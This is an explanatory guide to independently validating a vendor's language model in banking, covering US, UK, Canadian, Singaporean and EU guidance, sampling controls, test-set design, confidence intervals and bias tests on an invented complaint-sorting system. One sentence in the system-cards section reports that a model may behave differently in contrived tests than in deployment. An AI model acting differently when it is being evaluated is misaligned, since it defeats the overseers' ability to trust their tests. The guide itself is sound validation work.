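# How independent validation teams can challenge a vendor's language model

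## What does independent validation involve, and what does a vendor API take away?

Model validation means checking that a model does what its users rely on it to do. Banks have long done this for statistical models, such as those that estimate how likely a borrower is to default, and they usually give the job to people who did not build the model. These people now also have to check large language models, which are programs trained on vast amounts of text to continue whatever text they receive. In many cases, the model stays with a vendor such as OpenAI or Anthropic, and the bank sends it text and gets an answer back.

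Teams validate models because of model risk, the chance of harm from decisions based on a model that is wrong or misused. *Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026), issued jointly by the Federal Reserve and the two other main US bank regulators, warns that even an accurate model can carry high risk if a bank misapplies it. For example, a scorecard that predicts default well among salaried employees may be a poor guide to lending to market traders.

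### Who checks whom

Banks commonly divide responsibility for risk into three lines. The Institute of Internal Auditors (IIA), the profession's international body, maintains the usual description and revised it in July 2026 as one of its *Statements of Position*. *The IIA Updates Its Statement of Position on the Three Lines Model* (Mims, 2026) describes the division as follows. Managers and operational staff form the first line and own the risks of their daily work. Specialist risk functions form the second line, which monitors and challenges the first. Internal audit, the third line, gives independent assurance on the whole arrangement and makes no management decisions.

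A validator is a second-line specialist who tests a model that others built or bought. The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies ask internal auditors to judge whether the bank's model risk practices are rigorous and whether staff follow the policies. Auditors do not normally repeat the validator's tests.

Validation should be independent because developers tend to overlook assumptions they made without noticing, and whoever sponsored a model wants it approved. Independent validation is one of the five principles in the UK Prudential Regulation Authority's *Model risk management principles for banks* (2023), which cover vendor models as well as in-house ones. Under the text that took effect in May 2024, validators should take no part in development and have no stake in whether the bank approves the model. A bank can achieve this with separate reporting lines and incentives, or it can have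 an independent party review the test results.

Buying a model does not remove the conflict of interest, because a business unit that chose the vendor, signed the contract and promised savings has much the same stake in the model's approval as a developer would.

The US agencies put less weight on organisational structure. In their view, the quality of validation depends on how rigorous the review is, however the risk function is organised. They still require independence because it is part of their definition of effective challenge.

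### Effective challenge and the parts of validation

Effective challenge, as the Federal Reserve and the other agencies define it, is critical analysis by objective experts who evaluate model risk and "effect appropriate changes" throughout a model's life. The people doing it need three things:

- **expertise** to conduct a critical and objective challenge;
- **independence** sufficient to stay objective; and
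- **standing**, meaning the organisational influence to bring about change.

The agencies leave generative AI outside the scope of this guidance, but the definition is still the clearest available account of what a validator is for. "Effect" is its most demanding word, because a validator who writes an excellent report that nobody acts on has not provided effective challenge. The Prudential Regulation Authority gives examples of the authority that control functions need: to restrict a model's use, to recommend approval with conditions, or to grant a temporary exception. All three govern how the bank uses a model and none requires rebuilding it, which matters a good deal when the model belongs to a vendor.

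The agencies divide validation into three parts. One is assessing *conceptual soundness*, which means asking whether a model's design, data and assumptions suit its purpose. For a credit model, the validator asks why the developer chose particular variables and years of loan data. The agencies accept that for some models, comparing the model with others or using measures that help interpret its outputs is more practical than assessing its theory.

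*Outcomes analysis* compares a model's outputs with what turned out to be true. For example, if the model gave each borrower in a group a 2% chance of default, validators check whether about 2% of the group defaulted.

*Ongoing monitoring* repeats the checks as conditions change. The agencies list changes to look out for in products, exposures, activities, clients, the relevance of the data and market conditions, all of which are outside the model. That list is reasonable for a model the bank runs itself, which changes only when the bank changes it, but it omits the changes a vendor can make to a model it runs.

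### An invented example: sorting complaints

Suppose a bank receives 10,000 complaints a week and uses a vendor's language model to mark each one "escalate" or "routine". About 500 need escalation, perhaps because the customer alleges fraud or is in serious financial difficulty. To meet the bank's approval standard, the system must have a recall (the share of cases needing action that it catches) of at least 95%. In an average week, it may therefore miss no more than 25 of the 500.

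The bank has good reason to set its standard on recall rather than overall accuracy. A system that marked every complaint "routine" would be right 9,500 times out of 10,000 but would miss every complaint that needed escalation. However, a system that escalated everything would score 100% on recall, so the bank also has to track how many routine complaints reach its specialists.

### How a language model API works

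An API, or application programming interface, lets one program call another. With a vendor API, the bank's software sends text to an endpoint, an address that the vendor says serves one named model. The vendor's computers run the model and return the answer. The vendor keeps the model's weights, the numbers set in training that determine its behaviour.

Vendors charge for text by the token, which is a word or piece of a word. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra*, the documentation page for the company's most capable model, lists a price of $10 per million tokens sent and $50 per million returned. If each complaint and its instructions came to 1,000 tokens, sending a week's complaints would cost about $100 before the charge for the answers, so validators can afford to repeat their tests.

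To produce an answer, the model calculates a score for every token that could come next and converts the scores into probabilities. Software then draws one token, adds it to the text and starts again. The draw is called sampling, and a setting called temperature controls how strongly it favours the likeliest token. If token i has score z(i) and the temperature is T, the probability of drawing it is

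p(i) = exp(z(i)/T) / Σ exp(z(j)/T),

where the sum runs over all possible tokens j. Suppose that, for one complaint at a temperature of 1, "escalate" has a probability of 0.8 and "routine" has 0.2. The bank could send that complaint five times and expect one "routine". At a temperature of 0.5 the probabilities become 0.94 and 0.06, and as the temperature approaches zero the answer is "escalate" nearly every time. A related setting, top_p, drops the unlikely options altogether. As AWS's *Request and Response* describes it for older Claude models, the software adds up the options from the most probable down and cuts the list off once the total reaches top_p. With top_p at 0.75, only "escalate" would remain.

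Some APIs also return log probabilities (logprobs), which are the logarithms of the probabilities the model gave to possible next tokens. In this example, they would be about −0.22 for "escalate" and −1.61 for "routine". Logprobs are useful to a validator because the answer "escalate" alone looks the same whether the model gave it a probability of 0.99 or 0.51. The OpenAI API reference lists logprobs as optional output.

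Vendors have been withdrawing these controls from their newer models, many of which generate reasoning before they answer. OpenAI's *Using GPT-6* tells customers to remove temperature, top_p and logprobs from any request with reasoning switched on. Customers cannot switch reasoning off in GPT-6 Astra, although they can in some of the smaller models, such as GPT-6 Luna. According to Anthropic's change log, *Claude Platform* (2026), Claude Opus 4.8 returns an error if the customer sets a temperature other than the default. Anthropic's *Claude Platform release notes* (2026) carry a similar warning for Claude Haiku 5.5, a model for high-volume work released in October. Because a bank's choice of model affects how closely its validators can examine it, the bank would do well to consult them before choosing.

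The bank's software puts a system prompt, a set of standing instructions that might define what counts as "escalate", ahead of every complaint it sends to the vendor's model. It may also use retrieval, which means searching the bank's own documents for relevant passages, such as a paragraph of its complaints policy, and adding them to the request. The model, instructions, retrieval, filters and human steps together make up the system that marks complaints. Informa Connect's *How to validate AI outputs without a right answer?* (2026), an article for risk managers, argues that validators should validate the whole system.

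The model name in a request can be a pinned version or a moving alias. A pinned version is a name that the vendor says will keep pointing to the same model until the vendor retires it. A moving alias is a name that the vendor redirects from time to time, such as OpenAI's "chat-latest", for which OpenAI's *Changelog* records an update in August 2026. The spelling of a name doesn't reliably show which kind it is. Anthropic's *Model IDs and versioning* explains that "claude-sonnet-4-5" is an alias for the latest dated version, whereas the similar-looking "claude-sonnet-4-6" is pinned.

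Pinning a model version has limits. Anthropic commits not to update the weights behind a pinned name, but says that the request router, safety classifiers and sampling logic around the model can change, occasionally with minor effects on behaviour. Pinned versions also expire. Anthropic released Claude Fable 5 on 9 June 2026, and Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5* commits to keeping it available until at least 9 June 2027.

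### Which of the validator's tools survive

A validator who reviews an in-house credit model has five standard tools. They fare very differently with a vendor API.

| Tool | What it offers with an in-house credit model | What remains with a vendor API | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the code | Finds errors in the formula and its implementation | The bank's own prompt, retrieval and filters | Survives in part |
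| Inspect the data | Shows which borrowers and years the model learned from | Nothing on the training text beyond what the vendor publishes | Lost |
| Refit with other assumptions | Shows how far results depend on the developer's choices | Changes to the prompt, but not to the training | Lost |
| Rerun exactly | Confirms that the same inputs give the same score | The same request, with an answer that may differ | Survives in part |
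| Backtest | Compares predicted defaults with actual ones | Compares the system's marks with the correct marks on past complaints | Survives |

The code that validators can still inspect is worth reading carefully. A system prompt that defines "escalate" differently from the bank's policy, or a search that retrieves last year's policy, can cause as many missed complaints as a weakness in the model.

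The lack of access to training data is harder to compensate for. OpenAI gives GPT-6 Astra's knowledge cutoff as 30 April 2026, so a validator knows roughly when the training text ends but not what it contains. If the bank tests the system on complaints that were public before that date, the model may have been trained on them, in which case a high score would partly reflect recall of the training text.

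A credit validator can test a developer's judgement by refitting the model, for example without the recession years, and checking whether the scores change. Customers cannot refit a vendor's language model. Some vendors offer fine-tuning, which is further training on the customer's own examples, but OpenAI does not support it for GPT-6 Astra. Even where fine-tuning is available, it starts from a model the vendor has already trained, so it does not test the vendor's choices.

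According to the Informa Connect article, the assumption that a model can be rerun exactly was so basic to validation that nobody wrote it down. The Prudential Regulation Authority expects model risk to be higher where a firm cannot easily repeat a result. In place of exact reruns, the article proposes running the system many times on a fixed set of cases and reporting the spread along with the average. In its example, a quality score averaged 0.88 over twenty runs, with a standard deviation of 0.04, against a threshold of 0.85.

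The complaint system shows why the spread matters. Suppose one test finds 475 of the 500 complaints. The system may miss the same 25 every time because it does not recognise some type of complaint, or it may have a one-in-twenty chance of missing any given complaint on each run. A single run cannot distinguish these cases, and they call for different responses. If the misses are random and independent, running each complaint three times and taking the majority mark would raise recall to about 99%, but repetition would not help if the system always misses the same 25. Random misses would also make a single test an unreliable basis for approval, since the count would usually fall anywhere between about 465 and 485.

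Validators can still backtest a model behind a vendor API, because backtesting needs only inputs, outputs and the correct answers. Those answers take more work to obtain for a language model than for a credit model. A default shows up in the bank's accounts, but someone has to read a complaint to decide whether it needed escalation.

### Opaque, out of reach and liable to change

These losses have separate causes, which are easy to run together under the phrase "black box".

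One difficulty is that the model is opaque, partly because of secrecy. The Federal Reserve and the other agencies acknowledge that a vendor may withhold code, data and methodology, but say the principles of model risk management still apply. Disclosure would not make the model easy to explain. Some developers publish their models' weights, and a bank that ran such a model on its own machines would have every number in it but would still struggle to say why it marked a given complaint "routine". However, that bank could retrain the model, which would otherwise stay the same until the bank replaced it.

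A firm may also be unable to change a model that is fully transparent. If a credit bureau sold a score and published its formula, a validator could check every coefficient but couldn't change the model.

Finally, the model may change after validation. A validation report describes the system behind the API as it was on the days of the test. Software on a bank's own servers does not normally change until the bank installs an update. With an API, the vendor decides when to change the software around the model and when to retire the model.

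A vendor API presents all three obstacles, and a remedy for one may not help with the others. Fuller documentation from the vendor would help a validator judge conceptual soundness, but it would not reveal a change to a safety classifier next month. A contractual promise of notice would help with that, but if the model's recall fell below 95%, the bank would still have no way to retrain it. A validator with enough authority within the bank can have the prompt rewritten, send certain kinds of complaint straight to staff or refuse approval, but cannot order OpenAI or Anthropic to change a model.

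## Which rules govern a language model that a bank has bought?

Since April 2026, US bank regulators' guidance on model risk has excluded the kind of language model that a bank buys from OpenAI or Anthropic. The British and Canadian equivalents do not exclude it. The difference matters to validators because their power to refuse approval comes from the bank's own policies, and banks wrote many of those policies with supervisors in mind.

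Supervisory guidance describes practices that regulators consider sound. It is not law, but banks have had good reason to follow it because examiners, who inspect banks for the regulators, have used it as a reference.

### What changed in the United States in April 2026

SR 11-7 was the standard US guidance on model risk for fifteen years. The Federal Reserve and the Office of the Comptroller of the Currency (OCC), which supervises national banks, issued it in 2011, and the Federal Deposit Insurance Corporation (FDIC) adopted it in 2017. On 17 April 2026 the three agencies replaced it with the revised guidance that the definition of effective challenge comes from. The Federal Reserve calls the new guidance SR 26-2, and the OCC published it as Bulletin 2026-13, *Model Risk Management* (2026).

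The Federal Reserve and its fellow agencies now define a model as a "complex quantitative method, system, or approach" that uses statistical, economic or financial theory to turn data into quantitative estimates. The definition excludes spreadsheet arithmetic and software that follows fixed rules with no such theory behind it. A footnote also excludes from the guidance generative AI, which produces content such as text, and agentic AI, which takes actions such as making a payment, because the agencies consider both "novel and rapidly evolving". The guidance still covers other kinds of AI.

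This creates an odd boundary. Suppose the bank in the invented example replaced the vendor's language model with a conventional classifier trained on the bank's own past complaints. The classifier would estimate the probability that each new complaint needs escalation, and it would probably count as a model under SR 26-2. The guidance does not apply to the vendor's language model, even though it does the same job on the same complaints and the bank knows less about it.

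The exclusion is not an exemption from risk management. In the same footnote, the agencies say that a bank's own risk management and governance practices should guide its choice of controls for tools outside the guidance. The law firm Sullivan & Cromwell's *Federal Banking Agencies Issue Revised Guidance on Model Risk Management* (2026) reads this to mean that general expectations about risk management still apply to generative AI. The memo also compares the old and new texts in detail, and the main differences are these:

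| Matter | SR 11-7 (2011) | SR 26-2 (2026) |
|---|---|---|
| What counts as a model | Quantitative methods of any complexity | Complex quantitative methods, without generative or agentic AI |
| How often to review | At least once a year | No set interval |
| Independence | Specific suggestions, such as tying validators' pay to the quality of their work | Enough independence to stay objective |
| Vendor models | Evidence from the vendor about development, independent validation and contingency plans | An understanding of the model, monitoring and outcomes analysis |
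| Size of bank | No threshold at first; the FDIC set one of $1 billion in assets in 2017 | Mainly banks with more than $30 billion in assets |
| Force | Non-binding, but worded in terms of "supervisory expectations" | Non-compliance brings no supervisory criticism |

The change in the last row affects a validator's position even for models that the guidance covers. Under SR 11-7, a validator could warn a reluctant business unit that an examiner might object to a missed annual review. SR 26-2 does not call for an annual review, and the agencies have said they will not criticise a bank merely for departing from the text.

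According to another footnote, supervisors may still act against violations of law, or unsafe or unsound practices, that result from poor management of model risk. If the complaint system marked hundreds of fraud reports "routine" and the bank broke consumer law as a result, regulators could act on that breach. But they would be acting after the harm, and validation is supposed to happen before it.

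In April the OCC announced that the agencies planned to issue a request for information "in the near future" on model risk management, with particular attention to generative and agentic AI. The request would collect comments without setting standards, so it would not by itself bring language models back within the guidance.

### Why validators may borrow the vendor section

SR 26-2 does not govern a vendor's language model, but its short section on models and data that banks buy covers the same problem of how to validate a product when the seller withholds the details.

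The agencies describe it as sound practice for a bank to understand the vendor's model, including its conceptual soundness, design, development data and performance. The bank should then monitor the model and analyse outcomes to see whether it remains accurate, reliable and fit for purpose. If the bank has customised the product, it should document, justify and evaluate the changes. Either the bank's own staff or an outside party may do the validation.

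Most of this applies easily to the complaint system. The system prompt and the retrieval of policy documents are customisations, so the bank should be able to explain why its prompt defines "escalate" as it does and show how changing the wording affects recall. Validators can also still perform outcomes analysis by backtesting the system. Understanding the development data is hardest, because a vendor may publish little about its training text.

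Under this section of the guidance, missing vendor information changes how a validator tests a model but does not excuse the bank from testing it. The agencies accept that vendors may withhold information, but still call validation of vendor products an important element of model risk management. Orrick's *Agencies Overhaul Model Risk Management Guidance for Banks* (2026), a law firm's summary, describes the principles as applying even where banks "are unable to validate" third-party models. A business unit could use that phrase to argue that validation is pointless if the vendor will not cooperate, but the agencies' own wording gives that argument less support.

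Banks also have a practical reason to borrow from the older guidance when they must choose their own controls for language models. Their validators, model inventories and approval processes already work from it. Extending these costs less than creating a separate regime, and examiners will recognise the result.

Under the guidance, banks should also consider risk in aggregate, including how models depend on one another. If a bank used the same vendor API endpoint to sort complaints, summarise calls and draft replies, a single change by the vendor could affect all three. Validators who reviewed each use separately might overlook this shared dependence.

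The 2011 text is a better guide than SR 26-2 to contingency planning. It called for banks to keep contingency plans in case a vendor's product became unavailable, and SR 26-2 does not explicitly call for them. Sullivan & Cromwell advise banks that depend heavily on third-party models to consider that omission carefully. Language model vendors retire their models on a schedule, so a bank that uses one will eventually need a replacement.

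### The OCC's framework for examiners

On 4 November 2026 one of the three agencies, the OCC, addressed generative AI directly. Its *Super Intelligence* (2026), also known as Bulletin 2026-54, introduced a framework to help examiners assess how banks use AI in their ordinary business. Following an executive order, the OCC uses "super intelligence" for the technologies it previously called artificial intelligence, together with their promise and growing capabilities, so the term would cover the complaint system.

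The OCC's framework is a resource for examiners and creates no new duties for banks. Newsroom America's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Examiners' Review of Super Intelligence Use* (2026) reports that the OCC does not expect banks to assess themselves against it. The OCC notes that its April principles apply to non-generative AI, which makes the new framework more applicable to generative and agentic AI. This makes it the closest thing to a federal text on validating a bank's language model, although it guides only OCC examiners, not those of the Federal Reserve or the FDIC.

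The OCC suggests classifying each use by the potential consequences of failure, how much agency the bank has given the system, and how closely people oversee it, more than by its technical sophistication. In the OCC's example, a simple rules-based agent that can initiate transactions may present more risk than a sophisticated model that only helps staff with internal drafts. Uses with higher consequences may warrant tighter limits on autonomy, more human oversight and more independent validation.

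The complaint system shows why claims of human oversight need checking. Specialists read every complaint the system marks "escalate", so they will notice if it escalates a trivial one. Nobody with the same expertise reads the complaints marked "routine", which is where missed fraud reports end up. A bank could truthfully tell an examiner that people review the system's output while having no check on its most harmful errors.

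Morrison Foerster's *OCC Issues Supervisory Framework for Bank Use of Super Intelligence* (2026), a law firm's briefing, gives the fullest public account of the framework's components. It reports that some existing model-risk principles "may be instructive" for development, validation and monitoring. Banks may adjust the scope, frequency and independence of this work according to a use's potential consequences, how fast it changes, how much its answers to the same input vary (non-determinism), and how much it relies on third-party or continuously updated models.

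This passage comes closer to describing a vendor API than anything else US regulators have issued this year. A validator could use it to argue that a continuously updated model needs more frequent testing than an annual review, while a business unit could argue from the same sentence that full independence is impractical for a model that changes so often. The OCC's emphasis on consequences supports the validator's argument wherever an error could seriously harm customers.

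For monitoring, the framework distinguishes average performance from rare events that could cause material harm. The invented bank's approval standard reflects the same distinction because it is based on recall rather than overall accuracy.

The OCC places vendor risk in a group called "assurance", along with testing, documentation, internal audit and independent challenge. This group is meant to provide evidence that controls continue to work. Assurances that a vendor gave when the bank signed the contract are weak evidence of that a year later. According to Morrison Foerster, the range, rigour, frequency and independence of testing may vary with how much is at stake. For more consequential uses, a bank may also document and test how it would detect a failure, suspend the system and keep the business running.

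Under the framework, a bank "may" assess each use before deployment, and its controls "could" become more intensive as the consequences become more serious. The wording is permissive throughout, so a validator can use the framework to anticipate an examiner's questions but cannot cite it as a requirement.

### Vendor relationships and state-supervised banks

Separate guidance covers how a bank manages its suppliers, including the vendor of a language model. The current version dates from 2023. On 11 September 2026, the three agencies and the regulator of credit unions proposed to replace it, but the 2023 guidance stands until they adopt a final version. Newsroom America's *Four Federal Regulators Extend Comment Period on Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) reports that the deadline for comments was extended by a month, to 16 December.

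The proposal would be non-binding and less detailed. Morrison Foerster's *Banking Agencies Issue Proposed Updated Third-Party Risk Management Guidance* (2026) notes that the proposal omits the 2023 lists of factors to consider when negotiating contracts and monitoring suppliers. The agencies also accept that a newer technology company may be unable to share some information a bank requests, and that the bank may decide other factors make up for the gap. The bank would remain liable for what its suppliers do in carrying out regulated banking activities.

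The most significant change for validators may be which suppliers receive close attention. Under the 2023 guidance, banks oversee a supplier more rigorously if it supports a critical activity, and a significant effect on customers is enough to make an activity critical. The proposal would replace this test with one for "higher-risk" relationships. A relationship would qualify if its disruption could lead to a non-trivial violation of law, or if a disruption was materially likely to occur and could materially harm the bank's finances.

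The complaint system would probably meet the 2023 test because of its effect on customers. Under the proposal, the bank would have to show that a disruption could put the bank in breach of the law or damage its finances. "Disruption" also describes an outage better than a decline in quality. The bank would notice an outage within minutes and could send complaints to staff. But if recall fell from 96% to 90%, the system would miss about 30 additional serious complaints a week without any apparent disruption.

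The agencies would also recognise that banks can share the work, for example through a consortium or a standard-setting body. This could help validators because many banks buy the same few language models, and pooled tests of those models would spare each bank from starting alone. Each bank would still have to test its own prompts, documents and complaints.

State agencies supervise about 79% of US banks, according to *State bank examiners get a playbook for inspecting AI* (Pape, 2026). In September 2026 the agencies' umbrella group published this playbook of questions, documents and risk tiers, which state examiners may use when they inspect AI. It matters most for smaller banks, because SR 26-2 is aimed mainly at banks with more than $30 billion in assets.

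### Britain, Canada, Singapore and the European Union

The Prudential Regulation Authority's SS1/23 principles apply only to UK banks, building societies and large investment firms that have permission to calculate their capital requirements with their own models. SS1/23 defines a model more broadly than either US text because it allows the output to be qualitative. A label such as "escalate" therefore counts as a model's output, and nobody has to argue that it is a quantitative estimate.

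Under SS1/23, firms should satisfy themselves that a vendor's model has been validated to the same standard as their own models. They should also check that the vendor's data and assumptions are relevant, and validate their own use of the product. The validation standard is hard to meet for a language model, because even a vendor that has run thousands of general evaluations has probably never tested the model on a particular bank's complaints. Firms should also validate material changes, so they need to know when these occur.

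Canada's Office of the Superintendent of Financial Institutions (OSFI) published the final version of Guideline E-23 in September 2025, to take effect on 1 May 2027. It is wider than the British text because it covers federally regulated financial institutions generally, including insurers, and its definition of a model expressly includes AI and machine learning methods. The guideline applies to vendors' models. A bank that operates in both Toronto and New York could therefore have a complaint system that is covered by OSFI's guideline but not by the US model risk guidance.

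The Monetary Authority of Singapore (MAS), by contrast, has drafted guidelines specifically for AI. Its November 2025 proposal covers all financial institutions and includes generative AI and AI agents. Firms would keep an inventory of their AI, assess how much each use matters, and apply controls throughout the AI's life, covering third-party AI, testing, monitoring and changes. They would have a 12-month transition period after MAS issues the final guidelines.

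The European Union's rules are law and carry penalties, but their strictest requirements apply only to listed uses. The AI Act of 2024 treats assessing individuals' creditworthiness as high-risk, with an exception for detecting fraud. Sorting complaints is not a listed use, so the high-risk duties do not apply to a system that does only that. The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for these duties, but in November 2025 the European Commission proposed postponing them for listed uses such as credit scoring until December 2027 at the latest.

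Unlike the other texts, the Act also places duties on the vendor. Since August 2025, companies that put new general-purpose AI models on the EU market have had to give documentation to firms that build those models into their own systems. A separate law on digital resilience has governed banks' contracts with technology suppliers since January 2025. European validators therefore have a legal basis for requesting some information that US validators can get only by negotiation.

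### Room to adapt, or a gap?

Banks largely welcomed the US changes. Rob Nichols, president of the American Bankers Association, called the update necessary and practical in ABA Banking Journal (2026). He said that supervisors often assess banks' AI under the model risk framework, and that the earlier guidance predated major technological developments.

The argument for excluding language models is that the old validation methods suit them badly. Requiring validators to refit a vendor's model or inspect its training data would produce paperwork or stop banks from using the technology. Detailed guidance would also date quickly. Guidance written in 2024 around temperature settings and logprobs would already be out of date for many newer models.

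American Banker's *Regulators' guidance on model risk leaves many questions unanswered*, an opinion article, accepts much of this. It calls the removal of friction sound regulatory thinking, but distinguishes dropping a framework that does not fit from dropping one without replacing it. It predicts that examiners will still ask a bank how it tests generative AI and what its effective challenge consists of. Stanley (2026), in *Regulatory silence on generative AI isn't a license for inaction*, likewise argues that the pace of change may make definitive guidance impractical, but that banks still have a duty to face the risks.

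Others think examiners can manage with the tools they have, as Patrick Harker, a former president of the Federal Reserve Bank of Philadelphia, argues in *Bank examiners already have a good template for regulating AI* (2026). The strength of his argument depends on how freely examiners can use those tools. According to Law360's *Feds Urged To Nix Bank Examiner Limits Over AI Cyber Risks*, the senior Democrat on the Senate Banking Committee, citing growing risks from AI, has urged regulators to scrap recent policies that make it harder to issue and escalate supervisory criticism.

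The critics have the stronger argument about validation. The agencies could have kept the general principles for generative AI and left the methods open, as SS1/23 largely does. Generative AI is new, which is a good reason to avoid prescribing particular tests but a poor reason to stop expecting someone independent to test the system. The OCC's framework restores some of that expectation for national banks, though only as something an examiner may consider.

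The agencies have not stopped banks from setting stricter standards for themselves. If the invented bank's board requires any language model that sorts complaints to be independently validated and to have a recall of at least 95%, the validator can refuse approval under that policy, and internal audit can report any business unit that ignores it. But the board can also relax the policy when a promising product fails the test.

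## What can a validator test when the model's inside is closed?

A validator who intends to refuse approval needs evidence about the whole complaint system. The validator can read the bank's own parts of the system, but can test the vendor's model only by sending it text and checking the answers.

Informa Connect accepts that validating a closed vendor model leaves more residual risk than validating an in-house model. It recommends that firms explicitly include this risk in their risk appetite, the amount of risk they have agreed to bear.

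### What is left to read

The validator should start with the system's purpose and how the bank uses its answers. In the invented example, specialists do not read complaints marked "routine", so the effect of missing a fraud report depends largely on what other staff do with it. The report may only wait a few days if they read each complaint and can pass it on, but it may never reach anyone who can help if they close these complaints with a standard letter.

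Next, the validator compares the system prompt line by line with the bank's complaints policy. Suppose the policy treats a customer who cannot afford food as in serious difficulty, but the prompt mentions only missed loan payments. The validator can find that gap without running the model. *Effective Generative AI Model Risk Management* (Breeden, 2025), a consultancy's white paper, recommends that firms document their prompts, fine-tuning data and later adjustments instead of trying to audit the vendor's model.

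The validator checks which documents the retrieval system searches, who updates them and which passages it returns for a sample of complaints. The validator also checks the filters, because one that removes abusive language before the text reaches the model might also remove the sentence in which a customer reports a threat.

Human checks are easy to overrate. Breeden cites psychological research showing that people who watch for rare events become desensitised and come to rely on the automated answer. If the complaint system had a recall of 96%, it would miss 20 serious complaints a week, and fewer than one in 400 of the complaints marked "routine" would be serious. An employee who spot-checks the routine complaints could go for days without finding a serious one.

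### System cards and public benchmarks

When vendors release a new model, they often publish a system card that describes the model's abilities, its risks and the tests they ran. The card is good evidence of what the vendor looked for. But those tests do not cover the bank's prompt or complaints, and their results may not carry over to real use. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026), a developer's account of its own model, acknowledges that a model may behave differently in contrived tests than in deployment.

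The card is more useful as a guide to what to test. If it reports weaker results in Polish than in English, and the bank has many Polish-speaking customers, the validator knows to collect more complaints in Polish.

Public benchmarks are standard sets of test questions. Their questions and answers are often on the web, so the model may have been trained on them. The official answers also contain mistakes. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) gives an error rate of about 6.7% for MMLU, a widely used set of multiple-choice questions on academic subjects. A benchmark with that many errors cannot distinguish a model that is right 95% of the time from one that is right 96% of the time.

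Above all, the bank's task is different from the benchmark's. Scores vary a good deal even between benchmarks for the same task. *To Jev or Not to Jev* (2026) tested models on choosing the better of two answers, and d1-ultra scored 77% on one public set and about 87% on two others. Sorting a bank's complaints differs much more from a multiple-choice exam than those sets differ from each other.

### Building a private test set

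The bank therefore needs its own test set of real past complaints, each correctly labelled. At least two specialists should label every complaint without seeing the system's answer or each other's, and a third should settle disagreements. Even a few labelling errors matter, because four wrong labels among 400 serious complaints can move recall by one percentage point.

To find 400 serious complaints, which make up 5% of the total, specialists would have to read about 8,000 complaints drawn at random. At three minutes each, that would take 400 hours. Using complaints that staff escalated before the bank had the system would take less time. But those would not include the serious complaints that staff overlooked, and the system may well miss the same kinds. Specialists should therefore also re-read a random sample of the complaints that staff filed as routine.

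Serious complaints will then be far more common in the test set than in real life. Suppose the bank assembles 400 serious and 400 routine complaints, and the system catches 384 of the serious ones but also escalates 20 of the routine ones. In the test, 95% of the escalated complaints (384 of 404) are serious. In a live week with 500 serious and 9,500 routine complaints, specialists would receive 480 serious complaints and 475 routine ones at the same error rates. Over-sampling doesn't distort recall if the 400 serious complaints are a fair sample, but the validator has to reweight any figure that mixes the two groups.

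Some kinds of serious complaint are rare even among the 400. If 2% involve a carer emptying a customer's account, the set will contain about eight such cases. The validator can collect another 100 of these cases from earlier years and report the result separately.

Running the test means sending these complaints to the vendor. OpenAI does not train its models on API data unless the customer opts in, but its abuse-monitoring logs may contain prompts and responses. *Offering Zero Data Retention for frontier models* (2026) says OpenAI will keep neither after processing a request from an eligible customer. Anthropic's *API and data retention* describes a similar arrangement, but it does not cover some models. Anthropic's *Turn on data retention for a Workspace in a zero data retention* says Claude Fable 5.1 requires 30 days' retention unless Anthropic has expressly authorised an exception.

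Live complaints go to the same vendor, so the test adds little risk to customers' privacy if the same terms apply. The greater risk is that the complaints could enter a later model's training data, so that a good score on the test might reflect memory. The bank can reduce this risk by never sending the labels, replacing names and account numbers with invented ones, and holding back part of the set for future tests. It should also keep the set away from its own prompt writers, who might otherwise adjust the prompt until it works on these particular complaints.

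### Is 384 out of 400 enough?

The system caught 384 of 400 serious complaints, a recall of 96%, and the bank's standard is 95%. But another 400 complaints would have given a somewhat different figure, so the validator needs a range of plausible values for the true recall. The Wilson interval supplies one. If p is the observed recall, n the number of serious complaints and z a constant equal to 1.96 for 95% confidence, the interval is

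[p + z²/(2n) ± z √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/(4n²))] / (1 + z²/n).

With p = 0.96 and n = 400, the 95% confidence interval for recall runs from about 93.6% to 97.5%. "95% confidence" means that if the bank drew many such samples and calculated an interval from each, about 95% of the intervals would contain the true recall. Simpler formulas work badly when recall is near 100%. If a system missed nothing, the most common one would give an interval of zero width, however small the test.

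Because the interval extends below 95%, the test has not shown that the system meets the standard. It has not shown that the system fails either. To settle the matter at an observed recall of 96%, the lower end has to reach 95%, which happens when

n = z² × 0.95 × 0.05 / (0.96 − 0.95)² ≈ 1,825.

| Serious complaints tested | Caught | Observed recall | 95% Wilson interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 96 | 96% | 90.2% to 98.4% |
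| 400 | 384 | 96% | 93.6% to 97.5% |
| 1,825 | 1,752 | 96% | 95.0% to 96.8% |
| 3,500 | 3,360 | 96% | 95.3% to 96.6% |

Even 1,825 serious complaints may be too few. If the system's true recall is exactly 96%, the observed recall will fall below 96% about half the time, and the system will fail the test. The bank would need about 3,500 serious complaints for the system to have a four-in-five chance of passing.

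Improving the system may take less work than enlarging the test. With 400 complaints, the system passes if it catches at least 389. Raising its true recall from 96% to 98% would raise its chance of passing from about one in eight to about nine in ten. A better prompt could therefore save the specialists hundreds of hours of reading, provided the bank tests it on complaints that weren't used to write it.

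Eight complaints about carers can prove little. Even if the system caught all eight, the same formula would give an interval with a lower end of 68%. If it caught 100 out of 100, the lower end would be 96%.

The bank's policy should specify in advance whether 95% refers to the observed recall or to the lower end of the interval. Otherwise, once they see the result, the business unit will argue for the observed figure and the validator for the lower end.

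### Changing the input

A validator who cannot look inside a model can still learn what affects its answers by changing one thing at a time. In a rewording test, someone changes a complaint's words, spelling or order but keeps its meaning, and a specialist confirms that the correct mark has not changed. If the system escalates "my savings have gone" but not "there is nothing left in my savings account", the validator has found a weakness that a single recall figure would not show.

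The validator has to compare these results with repeated runs of the same input, because some answers change even when the input does not. *Quantifying non deterministic drift in large language models* (2026) tested an older model, GPT-4o mini, at a temperature of 0. About 24% of outputs were distinct when the input stayed the same, and 57% when it changed slightly. Those figures count any difference in wording, so a system that returns one of two labels should vary much less.

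Another test changes a customer attribute, such as a name that suggests a particular ethnic group, and keeps the facts the same. In *Biases in the Blind Spot*, Arcuschin, Chanin and colleagues (2026) automated this test and ran it on seven models making hiring, loan and university admission decisions. For each attribute, they produced two versions of an application and counted the pairs in which the decision differed. Gemma 3 27B approved loan applications that signalled good English 4.8 percentage points more often, and those in a formal tone 4.4 points more often. A bank has reason to run the same test if its customers write complaints in their second language.

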